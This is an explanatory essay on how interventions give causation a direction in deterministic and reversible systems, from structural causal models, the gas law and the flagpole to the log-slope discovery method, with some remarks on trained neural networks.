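# Causal direction in deterministic learned systems

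## How interventions give causation a direction

Causal direction is which of two things causes the other. Fire causes smoke and smoke does not cause fire, although each is a good sign of the other. This distinction is harder to state for deterministic learned systems, which are trained neural networks, or programs built around them, that always give the same output for the same input. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Many networks choose their outputs partly at random, but fixing both the input and the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices) produces the same run every time. Every quantity in that run follows exactly from others, and one can often solve the equations relating them in either direction, so it is unclear what would make one quantity the cause and another the effect.

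Events in time, steps in a computation, and causes and effects each have an order. These orders often match, but they can differ. For example, an astronomer's program can start from tonight's positions of the sun and moon and work back to an eclipse in antiquity. The eclipse comes later in the computation, but tonight's positions did not cause it. An account now common in statistics, computer science and philosophy defines causal order by interventions: X causes Y if changing X from outside, in the right way, would change Y, though most of the difficulty lies in specifying the right way.

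The standard example is a barometer. Its needle drops before a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both the low reading and the storm. Pressure is their common cause, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlated although neither affects the other. A person who sees the needle drop has reason to expect a storm. A person who pushes the needle down with a finger has no such reason. With X for the reading and Y for the storm,

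P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

The left-hand expression is the probability of a storm given that one sees the reading x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator marks a value that someone has set. Pearl explains in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009) that probability theory had no way to write this, because its vertical bar already means "given that we see".

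### Replacing one equation

To work out what follows from do(X = x), one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

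Suppose the gas is connected (1), the knob is on high (3), someone has pressed the igniter (1) and the meat is on (1). The gas level is then 3, the flame is 3, and the meat comes out well done (3). To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare (1), but the gas level stays at 3 because nothing in its equation has changed. A change to one variable spreads only to the variables that depend on it, directly or through others, which gives the model its direction.

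Pearl calls the operation surgery on equations, and defines a cause by it: Y is a cause of Z if, once the equation for Y is gone, the solution for Z depends on the value put in Y's place. The definition makes sense only if each equation stands for a separate mechanism that someone could disrupt without disturbing the rest. It also requires knowing which equation belongs to which variable, and ordinary algebra does not keep track of that. Pearl shows this with a circuit of two parts, one that doubles its input and one that adds 1:

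Y = 2X, Z = Y + 1.

The same relations hold in a second circuit wired the other way round, where Z is the input:

Y = Z − 1, X = Y / 2.

Observation alone cannot distinguish the two circuits, because every triple of values that satisfies one circuit's pair of equations also satisfies the other's. Setting Y to 0 does distinguish them. For an input that gives X = 3 without intervention, the values are as follows.

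| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either circuit, undisturbed | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| First circuit after do(Y = 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second circuit after do(Y = 0) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Adding and subtracting the equations yields further pairs with the same solutions, but in these pairs no equation is "the equation for Y", so there is none for the surgery to remove. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that physics has no place for causes. Pearl reads the argument as resting on the symmetry of equations such as Newton's f = ma, which fixes any one of its three quantities from the other two, yet people say that force causes acceleration and never the reverse. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" describe different models, which differ in the equation that an intervention would remove.

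Two models can also fit the same observations but differ on whether one variable affects another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, by James Woodward, starts from Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for unmeasured influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Take a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, so that d = 3. Both versions fit the same data on X, Y and Z. An intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by 2 in the original pair of equations but doesn't change Z in the rewritten pair. In the rewritten pair, U is part of the leftover terms for both Y and Z, so it acts as a hidden common cause, but data on the three measured variables cannot rule that out.

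A system is deterministic if its state at one time, with all its inputs, fixes its later states. It is reversible if a later state also fixes the earlier ones. The grill is deterministic but not reversible, because the meat could be raw either because the flame was off or because nobody put the meat on. Pearl's circuit is reversible, since Z = 7 fixes Y = 6 and X = 3.

Determinism can seem to leave no room for interventions, because nothing in the system could have gone otherwise given its inputs. But surgery does not need any looseness in the equations. Four outside values fix everything in the grill exactly, and after the surgery the same four values and the line Flame = 1 fix everything exactly again. Chance plays no part at either stage. What an intervention does need is something outside the modelled system to take over the variable, such as a cook who pours in kerosene and strikes a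 match, and the cook may be as deterministic as the grill. (Pearl accepts that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe, which has no outside; the philosopher David Lewis imagined a small miracle making the change.)

### Four conditions on a clean intervention

Surgery on paper is clean by definition. An action in the world may not be, and Woodward's version of the theory lists what the action has to satisfy. Let I be the process that changes X, in a test of whether X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

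- M1: I is the only cause of X. A finger resting lightly on the barometer needle fails this, because the pressure still helps to move the needle.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that misses X. A drug trial fails if being handed a pill speeds recovery through the patients' expectations. Recovery then goes with taking the drug even if the drug is inert.
- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that misses X. An experimenter who reads the pressure and sets the needle to match fails this. The pressure now acts through the experimenter's choice, and needle and storm stay correlated.
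- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path through X. A trial fails if the nurses who give the drug also put the treated patients on a better diet.

M2 and M4 overlap, since the better diet also affects the outcome without going through the drug. M1 is stricter than much good research requires. If an experiment gives people random amounts of money on top of their usual income, their jobs still affect how much they have to spend, but the random part is enough to reveal the effects of income. Researchers call this a soft intervention.

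In a deterministic system, the size of X's effect on Y is the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x, minus the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to x′ in the same background. This difference can depend on the background. Setting the flame to 1 instead of 3 makes the meat rare instead of well done if the meat is on the grill, but has no effect on the meat if it is still in the kitchen.

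Changing X alone can also miss a real influence. Suppose X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through a third variable. Intervening only on X then leaves Y unchanged. This happens in genetics when switching off one gene complex activates a dormant one that does the same job, so the trait survives. Geneticists address this by keeping the backup inactive and then switching off the first complex. Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which Eberhardt quotes, includes this kind of control: X is a direct cause of Y if a possible intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed.

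### Which interventions count as possible

Versions of the theory differ on what "possible" means in that definition. Pearl's surgery is a setting intervention, which replaces an equation with a fixed value whether or not any real process could do so. A possibility-constrained intervention counts only if a coherent process could carry it out without also influencing the effect by another route.

An intervention need not be practicable, or even physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to shift the moon would probably also pull on the oceans, which would violate M2. Woodward still counts the intervention as possible, because Newtonian theory determines what the tides would do if only the moon moved. Physicists reason in the same way about a blow delivered at a single instant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation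 and Manipulability*, such an impulse presumably corresponds to nothing real, but its mathematics is sound and supports sensible claims about its effects.

The two notions give different results where a law ties quantities together too closely. General relativity has equations that link the matter and energy in a region to the geometry of spacetime there. One can set the matter and energy, calculate the geometry, and conclude on the setting view that matter causes geometry. But specifying the matter and energy already requires reference to the geometry, so arguably no process could change the one and leave the other to respond. On the constrained view the law is then not causal. Entangled particles raise a similar problem. A conservation law links their spins, so a setting intervention on one yields a value for the other, but physicists commonly take theorems about signalling to show that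 nobody can use one particle to control the other. An artificial example shows the contrast more clearly. Let X record whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, and Y whether it is warm-blooded. A setting intervention on X is well defined in the equation Y = X, although no one has a coherent idea of turning a particular lizard into a kitten.

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an everyday example. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can work longer without cutting at least one of the other three. The question of what longer work does to health, apart from the sleep or exercise it displaces, therefore has no clear answer.

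The setting view therefore tends to count a relationship as causal wherever a law supports a calculation, while the constrained view requires more. Woodward sees advantages in the constrained view, particularly in physics, but admits that its notion of possibility is not very clear. The choice matters a good deal for a deterministic system, because exact dependence is everywhere in it and the setting view risks counting all of it as causal.

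### The charge of circularity

All four conditions use the word "cause", so the definition is circular if it is meant to reduce causation to something else, and Woodward agrees that it reduces nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the circularity is harmless because the conditions never mention the link under test. To find out whether a drug aids recovery, an experimenter has to know that a coin toss decides who gets it and that the toss can affect recovery only through the drug, but doesn't have to know whether the drug works. Pearl's formulation is more open to the charge of circularity because it requires surgery on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including any mechanism that runs from X to Y.

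In *Taking Control* (2020), the philosopher Henning Strandin rejects the reply. Strandin argues that Woodward's analysis is viciously circular as an account of what causation is, but keeps part of it as a theory of how people learn about causes by manipulating things. This is a serious loss for the philosophical project, but it matters less to an experimenter, provided that the causal knowledge the test assumes is firmer than the claim it tests.

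Circularity does harm when people decide whether an action counts as the right intervention by checking whether its result fits the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined dialogue. Omar has two correlated quantities, A with mean 0 and variance 1, and B with mean 0 and variance 2; their covariance is 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. This prediction could fail, because if B caused A instead, setting B to 5 would move the mean of A to 2.5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5 and finds that A is always 1. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. Eventually some action makes B equal 5 without disturbing A, and Sofia announces that the model has passed.

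Sofia accepted an action as an intervention on B only when its result matched the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every model that fits the passive observations passes every test, whichever way its arrows point. The rule is also hard to avoid. They list four requirements that each look reasonable:

- an action that produces exactly the result of some modelled intervention counts as that intervention;
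- no action counts as two interventions with different results;
- the verdict on an action does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has in mind;
- an action that creates dependencies foreign to the model counts as no intervention at all.

Any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change what one observes. One way to avoid this is to drop the first requirement and count only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes entirely. Some results then can't be explained away, and they refute the model. Janzing and Garrido Mejia instead choose a set of elementary actions, stipulate that each acts on only one variable, and define causal direction in terms of those actions. Both proposals fix what counts as an intervention before the result is known, and the causal direction depends on that choice.

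Pienaar (2018), in *Quantum causal models via QBism*, takes this objection further by considering a quantum circuit with a measurement W in the middle, a measurement A before it and a measurement D after it. To intervene on W, the experimenter discards the system that arrives at its input and sends a freshly prepared one from its output. The choice of preparation can affect D but not A. However, the time-reversed circuit fits the statistics observed without intervention equally well, and an intervention on that circuit affects A but not D. Defining the intervention therefore requires choosing which side of W is the input, and that choice already fixes the causal direction.

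The statistics are symmetric only for a special class of measurements. Ordinary data often contain some evidence of direction, because two effects of a common cause are usually correlated while two independent causes of a common effect are not. But the point about labels also holds outside the quantum setting. Woodward's reply avoids assuming the link between X and Y in advance, whereas Pienaar objects to an assumption built into the idea of acting on X. Pienaar accepts that experimenters only influence what comes later, but argues that this fact comes from experience, through the direction in which entropy (roughly, disorder) increases in the laboratory, and cannot be derived from the causal model.

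### Agents and their point of view

If the direction comes from the experimenter, agents may belong in the theory of causation, as Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993. In their agency theory, A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This definition seems circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price hoped to avoid the circularity by arguing that everyone knows from childhood what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, and can learn what "bringing about" means from such cases without already having the concept of a cause, much as people learn "looks red" from red things.

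Freedom is the wrong requirement for an intervention because free actions can still produce misleading correlations. The experimenter who matches the needle to the pressure acts freely, and so does the doctor whose pill works through expectation. M2 and M3 exclude both cases. The agency theory also has trouble with causes that no agent can manipulate. Menzies and Price said that friction between continental plates counts as a cause of earthquakes because the situation resembles small models that seismologists can operate. Woodward objects that small models often fail to scale up, so the model must share the same causal process as the real situation, which puts a causal notion back into the definition. On Woodward's account, a natural event with the right causal history can be an intervention even if no agent is involved.

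In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) gives up trying to define causation and instead tries to explain why creatures like us came to talk of causes. On this view, Woodward's conditions can be kept, but they do not remove the agent's perspective. Price imagines agents in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction of time. They would call our past their future, and they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which effects. Price compares causal terms to the word "foreigner". Foreigners are real, and people on both sides of a border correctly apply the word to each other, with the same meaning.

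Nobody has met such agents, and the example shows at most that the concept could be applied in the opposite direction. Price's account of deliberation starts from a more familiar case, a person deciding what to do. That person treats some matters as open and everything else as fixed. Whatever the person knows, or could find out before choosing, must count as fixed, because people cannot take themselves to know already what they are still able to decide. Price concludes that causal judgements depend on what an agent can know before acting and on what it takes to be under its control, so two agents who differ in either respect can disagree about what causes what, even if both run forward in time.

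## Two quantities tied by an exact equation

A cylinder holds a fixed amount of gas under a piston, and a water bath keeps the gas at a constant temperature. Pressure times volume is then constant. Suppose P × V = 200, with P in kilopascals and V in litres. Knowing either quantity is enough to calculate the other, so the equation gives no reason to call one the cause of the other.

An experimenter can change the gas in two ways. If the piston slides freely, adding weights raises the pressure, and the gas shrinks until P × V is 200 again. If a bolt holds the piston in place, the bolt's position sets the volume, which determines the pressure. Heckerman and Shachter use this example in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), though their gas exchanges no heat with its surroundings and so obeys a slightly different equation. They conclude that pressure causes volume with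 respect to the weights, and volume causes pressure with respect to the bolt. The experimenter can't use both methods at once, because weights don't affect the gas when the piston is bolted.

Pearl's surgery on equations can produce a physically impossible state here. A model of the free piston has two equations, P = L and V = 200/P, where L is the load per unit area from the weights and the atmosphere. Surgery on the volume replaces V = 200/P with V = 1 and leaves the pressure at L. The gas cannot be in the resulting state because PV no longer equals 200.

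| | Pressure (kPa) | Volume (litres) | P × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free piston, no weights | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Free piston, load doubled | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Piston bolted at 1 litre | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Surgery on V in the free-piston model | 100 | 1 | 100 |

When a real bolt holds the piston, the force balance P = L no longer has to hold, but the gas law still does. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, argue that structural causal models cannot represent such laws properly, because the gas law is not the equation for any single variable and holds under every intervention. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, adds that describing an intervention on such a law requires naming both the quantity that someone sets and the quantity that responds. For example, "warm the gas" is incomplete because warming raises the pressure if the piston is bolted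 and the volume if it is free.

### Where the direction comes from

Heckerman and Shachter define causes relative to the decisions available. A set of variables counts as causes of x if any two decisions that give those variables the same values also give x the same value, and no smaller set will do. When each of two quantities determines the other, this definition makes each a cause of the other. Their example is a bet on a coin toss, where the bettor wins exactly when the bet matches the coin. With respect to the choice of bet, matching and winning cause each other. If cheating is possible, matching no longer determines winning, because the bettor could match and still lose.

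By the same reasoning, volume is also a cause of pressure when the weights are the only thing anyone can change. A list of decisions therefore isn't enough to determine the causal direction. One also has to know that the weights act on the pressure through the balance of forces, and on the volume only through the gas law.

Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, argues that the direction comes from this physical set-up, meaning which quantities are held fixed, which can vary, and which vary independently of others. Some philosophers, finding no causal direction in the laws of physics alone in cases like this, have concluded that it comes from us. Woodward replies that a fact can be objective without following from the laws. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, instead treat causality as subjective, a way of modelling the world that helps an agent to act even where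 influences are symmetric. The cylinder example supports Woodward's view, since two people with different aims would agree about what happens when someone moves the bolt.

The equation P × V = 200 does not define a causal direction by itself, but adding a description of the piston does. For some other exact equations, even a description of the system does not define a direction. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats "total cholesterol = HDL + LDL" as a constraint on the variables, separate from the causal equations. Nobody can raise the total without raising HDL or LDL.

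### Why independence tests fail

Now suppose an observer has only a table of pressures and volumes from many cylinders. The pistons are either all free or all bolted, but the observer doesn't know which. In both cases, every pair of values satisfies P × V = 200.

The usual methods for inferring causes from such tables rely on conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any information about the other. The methods look for a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, that would produce the independences in the data. They assume faithfulness, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) defines as the condition that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

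With only two quantities, observation alone can't show which causes the other, because "pressure causes volume" and "volume causes pressure" both imply only that the two are dependent. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2021) note in *D'ya like DAGs?* that any joint distribution of two variables fits a causal model in either direction. Inferring the direction from observation requires a further assumption about the functions or the distributions.

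More variables usually help, but exact relations can defeat the tests even then. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X fixes Y exactly. A bolted piston with a slightly unreliable pressure gauge is such a chain, with volume as X, pressure as Y and the gauge reading as Z. The PC algorithm, a standard method, deletes the link between two variables if it finds that they are independent given others. It makes two deletions here:

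- It deletes the link between volume and reading, because volume adds nothing for someone who knows the pressure. This is correct, since volume affects the gauge only through pressure.
- It deletes the link between pressure and reading, because pressure adds nothing for someone who knows the volume. This is an error, and it leaves the gauge connected to nothing.

Existing methods only partly solve this problem. An extended set of rules called D-separation takes exact relations into account, but *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) notes that it does not capture every independence they create. Other methods detect the exact relations first, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), they narrow the answer only to a class of graphs that the tests cannot tell apart. A neural network with a fixed random seed is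 an extreme case, because its input determines every number inside it. Given the input, none of its internal quantities vary, so they all count as independent of one another.

### The flagpole

Exact relations are less of a problem when there are three quantities and few candidate explanations. In a well-known example that the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1965, a flagpole of height H casts a shadow of length S when the sun is at angle A above the horizon. Any two of these fix the third, since S = H / tan A. Yet people say that the height explains the shadow, not the reverse.

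Woodward infers the causal direction from which quantities are independent. Across many poles and times of day, height and sun angle are unrelated, while shadow length is related to both. We would expect this if height and angle were separate causes of shadow length. If shadow length and angle were separate causes of height, they should be unrelated to each other, but they are related. A 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres with the sun at 30 degrees, 10 metres at 45 degrees and 5.8 metres at 60 degrees. The reversed account leaves unexplained why shadow length and sun angle change together all day in exactly the way that keeps the height at 10 metres.

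The argument assumes that these are the only two candidates and that there is no hidden common cause. Under these assumptions it does not need faithfulness, and it also works on the gas if temperature varies between cylinders. Among bolted cylinders, volume is unrelated to temperature and pressure depends on both, while among free ones, pressure is unrelated to temperature and volume depends on both. Warmer gas under a free piston has a larger volume at the same pressure, so volume can change without changing the pressure. If all the cylinders are at the same temperature, this evidence is missing.

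### The average log slope

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, proposed a method for exactly this situation, with two quantities and no noise. They postulate that the distribution of the cause and the function from cause to effect are independent, because they come from separate mechanisms in nature. In the simplest version, one rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that y = f(x), where f is increasing and invertible. With p(x) as the density of x (how thickly the data lie around each value), one then calculates

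C = ∫₀¹ ln f′(x) p(x) dx.

C is the average, over the data, of the natural logarithm of the slope of f. The method takes x as the cause if C is negative and y if C is positive. The same calculation for the inverse function gives −C, so the method chooses the direction with the smaller average log slope.

Since f rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, its slope averages 1. The logarithm of a varying quantity averages less than the logarithm of its average, so ln f′ averages less than ln 1 = 0 unless f is a straight line. If the inputs are no denser where f is steep than elsewhere, averaging over the data gives about the same negative number. This independence fails in the reverse direction, because outputs are denser at the values where f is flat, and the inverse function is steep at those values.

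For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let y = x². The slope is 2x, and the average of ln(2x) is ln 2 − 1 = −0.307. The method correctly picks x as the cause.

Daniušis and colleagues tested the log-slope method on 51 pairs of real quantities, many of them noisy, with known causal directions. Two versions, which rescale the data differently, were right on 78% and 76% of the pairs. A rival method that uses noise as evidence gave an answer for 82% of the pairs and was right on 95% of those. Each approach got about 40 pairs right, but the log-slope method made about 11 errors and the rival about 2. However, the rival method can't be used on an exact equation because it depends on noise.

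They also used water levels from 22 German cities along the Rhine, recorded every 15 minutes from 1990 to 2008. Upstream levels affect downstream levels, so the causal direction is clear for each of the 231 pairs of cities. The two versions were right on 189 pairs (82%) and 193 pairs (84%). Both results are well above chance, but the pairs share 22 gauges, so they are not 231 independent tests.

In simulations without noise, the method was right at least 85% of the time for 21 of 25 combinations of input distribution and function, and never right for the other four. One of those four was y = x² with the inputs concentrated near 1, where the curve is steepest. A later benchmark, *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), found that the version that rescales the data to the interval from 0 to 1 did little better than chance on simulated data, though most variants beat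 chance on real pairs. Slightly perturbing the real data changed the accuracy of some variants a great deal.

### The same data from opposite causes

The failure is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose y = x² still holds, but x has density 2x, so larger values are more common. The average of ln(2x) is now ln 2 − 0.5 ≈ +0.193, and the method wrongly identifies y as the cause.

No other analysis of these data could do better without a further assumption. With this density for x, y is uniform, so drawing y uniformly and then computing x = √y gives the same distribution of pairs. Setting x by hand changes y in the original process but not in the second. Each process therefore has a well-defined direction, but it cannot be inferred from these data. The gas equation alone, by contrast, has no direction.

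Woodward considers a related worry about roulette wheels, which turn uneven inputs into even outcomes, so the log-slope method would tend to take the outcomes as the cause. Woodward answers that a wheel produces even outcomes from almost any distribution of inputs, and that seeing the mechanism stay the same while the inputs change would settle the direction. This evidence is weaker for an exact, invertible equation. Woodward shows for quantities with two values that if P(Y | X) stays fixed while P(X) changes, then P(X | Y) must change, which reveals the direction. But the proof assumes that the conditional probabilities are not 0 or 1. When y = x² exactly, x = √y is just as exact, and both equations hold however the inputs change.

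The independence of cause and function thus needs support from outside the data. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, base it on how a process starts. They postulate that if the initial state is prepared without knowledge of the mechanism, then knowing one does not shorten the shortest computer program that describes the other. In their example, particles bounce off an uneven wall, each crossing a line at position x on the way in and at position y on the way out. Only the outgoing positions contain information about the shape of the wall.

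The same postulate links causal inference to thermodynamics. Suppose the mechanism is reversible and the final state has a shorter description than the initial state. Anyone who knew the mechanism could then describe the initial state more briefly, by giving the final state and running the mechanism backwards. The postulate rules this out, so the state's shortest description cannot shrink by more than a small constant. This is a counterpart of the law that entropy does not decrease.

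### Functions fitted to their inputs

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) connects the postulate to the hypothesis in machine learning that extra examples without answers help a system predict causes from effects, but not effects from causes. If the distribution of the cause contains no information about the function, a system can't learn anything about the function from more causes without their effects.

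Inside a trained network, there is no reason to expect this independence. Training adjusts the network's functions to the inputs they receive, which is the opposite of preparing an input without knowledge of the mechanism. The failed example above has just this form. When x has density 2x, the share of inputs below any value x is x², so the function matches the distribution of its inputs exactly. A component trained to spread its outputs evenly over their range would learn such a function for whatever inputs it received. Its slope at x would equal the density p(x), and its average log slope would be

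∫₀¹ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

which is positive for every distribution except the uniform one. The log-slope method would get the direction wrong for every such component, apart from the uniform case, where it would give no answer. Other kinds of training need not have this effect, and the method might do well on some trained components. But its success on river levels is no evidence that it would, because nothing fitted the river to its water levels in this way.

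A network's causal direction can also differ from that of the system it models. Kalinin notes that nothing in a fitted model distinguishes cause from effect in the data, and that the analyst usually chooses which quantity to predict. A network trained to predict volume from pressure would work equally well for free and bolted pistons. Changing its input changes its output, but overwriting the output does not change the input. So pressure comes before volume in the network's causal order, even when the data come from bolted cylinders, where volume causes pressure.

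## A reversible world in which influence still runs forward

The gas law can be solved in either direction, and a description of the piston supplies the causal order. A whole world has nothing outside it that could supply this order. If its law also runs equally well forwards and backwards, the law alone doesn't explain why influence reaches the future and not the past. A three-bit world is enough to show what else is needed.

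Call the bits b, i and r. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. At each step b and i stay as they are, and r changes to

r′ = r XOR b XOR i.

r flips when b and i differ. Applying the rule twice restores the original state, so the same rule runs this world backwards. Suppose r starts at 0 and two independent fair coin tosses set b and i. The table begins with the history in which b = 1 and i = 0.

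| | b | i | r at the start | r after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip i at the start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip only the later r, run backwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip the later r, keep r = 0 at the start, change b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the later r, keep r = 0 at the start, change i | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping i at the start flips the later r and leaves b alone. Flipping only the later r and running backwards gives a start with r = 1, which violates the starting condition. If we keep the condition, a different later r requires a different b or i. "If r were now 0, b or i would have been different" is a backtracking counterfactual, a statement that if the present were different, the past would have been different. The condition does not determine which of the two bits would have differed. The last row is the same history as the second, so influence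 and backtracking can lead to the same alternative history, although we hold different things fixed in each case.

The starting condition makes the start differ from the end. At the start, the three bits carry no information about one another. One step later, r equals b XOR i, so any two of the bits determine the third. Running the world backwards from there begins with inputs correlated in exactly the way needed to return r to 0 every time. If a third coin flip set r at the start, all eight states would be equally likely both before and after the step, and no statistics would distinguish past from future. If the condition r = 0 held at the later time instead, with b and i still independent, i would influence the earlier r.

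The condition does not imply that an intervention cuts a variable off from its past rather than its future. Replacing the equation r′ = r XOR b XOR i with a fixed value for r′ leaves the start unchanged. But the equation r = r′ XOR b XOR i is equally true, and setting r′ in that version changes the start. The condition favours the first version because its inputs are independent, much as the log-slope method favours the direction in which cause and mechanism are independent.

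Some of the dependence is one-way even without the condition. Flipping i changes the later r, but flipping the later r and running backwards never changes the earlier i. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, notes the same feature in the map that takes (A, B) to (A, A + B), and sets it aside because such a map is not time-reversal invariant. However, the same map describes a free particle with velocity A and position B over one unit of time, and the particle's motion is reversible in the usual sense, which includes reversing the velocity. A mirror-image dependence removes the direction, since flipping i at the later time and running backwards changes the earlier r.

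### Hidden digits and visible arrows

In the three-bit world, the later r could not have been different without a visible difference in b or i. A world with hidden detail has more room. Ebtekar and Hutter (2024), in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, construct one that is deterministic and reversible in full detail, but follows a causal model with arrows only towards the future once one ignores the detail. Describing a system by groups of detailed states in this way is called coarse-graining. The construction has four parts:

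1. Each system has a visible state, such as a whole number, and an endless row of hidden digits, each between 0 and m − 1.
2. At each event, the row of one system shifts by one place and brings a new digit to the centre.
3. A reversible rule turns the visible state and the central digit into a new visible state and a new digit. The rule can depend on the visible states of other systems, which is how one system influences another.
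4. At the start, the hidden digits are independent of one another and of the visible states, and all their values are equally likely. The visible states can start in any way at all.

*Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) compares the shift to a conveyor belt. Each event uses a digit that has not yet interacted with anything visible. Only the world's initial state is random, but to someone who sees only the visible states, each new digit acts like the roll of a fair m-sided die.

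In Ebtekar and Hutter's example, m is 3. A walker starts at 0, and each move adds the central digit, minus 1, to its position. Between two moves, a memory that starts at 0 copies the position by XOR. Suppose the central digit is 2 at the first move and 0 at the second.

| Time | Event | Walker | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The digit 2 moves the walker up by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The memory copies the walker | 1 | 1 |
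| 3 | The digit 0 moves the walker down by 1 | 0 | 1 |

When this history is played backwards, two things happen that Ebtekar and Hutter call "miracles". Between times 3 and 2 the walker moves to exactly the number in the memory, although the two do not interact. Between times 1 and 0 it returns to 0. Both happen whatever the digits are. Forwards, the rule for an event alone gives the chance of each outcome, here one in three for each move, but backwards the chances also depend on the other events and on the start. This is why the arrows of the coarse-grained model point forwards.

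The direction of influence depends on when the hidden digits are independent, and is not built into the rules. It points away from that time, so before then it would point towards the past. If someone replaces the hidden digits at time 3 with fresh random ones and then runs the rules backwards, the walker takes two more random steps instead of undoing the first two, and can end up anywhere from −4 to 4. Ebtekar and Hutter compare this to trying to unstir coffee by moving the spoon in reverse.

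Hidden digits also mean that backtracking can leave the visible past unchanged. If the walker had been at 1 at time 3, with the memory still at 1, the second digit would have been 1 instead of 0. The starting condition allows this, and everything visible up to time 2 would have been the same. The past would still have been different, but only in a hidden digit.

The maps prove that a deterministic, reversible law is compatible with a one-way causal order, but not that this is why our universe has one. Ebtekar and Hutter supply the fresh digits by design. In real physics the digits would have to come from something like chaotic motion, and Ebtekar and Hutter draw no firm conclusion about that.

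### A low-entropy past

The usual candidate for the real universe's starting condition is a state of very low entropy near the Big Bang. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer base the direction of influence on this condition, called the "Past Hypothesis". Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, describes Albert's version, which combines it with deterministic laws of motion and a uniform probability distribution over the detailed states compatible with it.

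On Albert's account, x causes y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To test the second condition, we change the large-scale description of the present so that x does not happen, and keep everything else in it the same. We then take all the detailed states that fit the changed description, discard those that did not come from the low-entropy beginning, and run the others forwards or backwards to see in how many of them y happens.

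If y lies in the future, it can easily happen in almost none of the histories that contain the altered present. If y lies in the past, the present usually contains records of it, and the altered present contains them too, so y still happens in nearly every history. They are records because of the low-entropy beginning. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* (Ismael, 2023) gives the example of half-mixed coffee. Given only the laws and the probabilities, the coffee was most likely more mixed earlier. Adding the low-entropy beginning makes it overwhelmingly likely that the coffee was less mixed earlier, so its present state is evidence that someone poured in cream.

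Events that left no records are a problem for this account. In an example that Stradis credits to Douglas Kutach, Atlantis existed but left no trace, and someone now keeps their fingers still. In the altered present, they click their fingers, there is still no trace of Atlantis, and almost none of the histories contain it. By Albert's test, keeping the fingers still caused Atlantis to exist. Albert accepts this but replies that nobody could detect such a case, because without records there would be no reason to believe in Atlantis.

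Stradis answers that the past must then be full of such cases. A carp that splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty has left no obvious record either, so everything we do now would cause it to have splashed. To avoid this, Stradis denies that records vanish. The splash makes a wave and attracts a curious heron, and these leave further traces, which spread until nobody can recognise them. If the traces still exist, they fix the splash in the altered present's past as well. Stradis gives the same reply to the charge that Albert's account lets us control the past, because if records persist, there are few or no unrecorded events to control. This reply depends on how much of a splash survives for more than a thousand years, which would be very hard to check.

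An interventionist can answer more simply that the probability of Atlantis is close to zero in both the actual and the altered present, so the fingers make no difference to it. Albert's test finds a cause only because it compares what actually happened with what would probably have happened.

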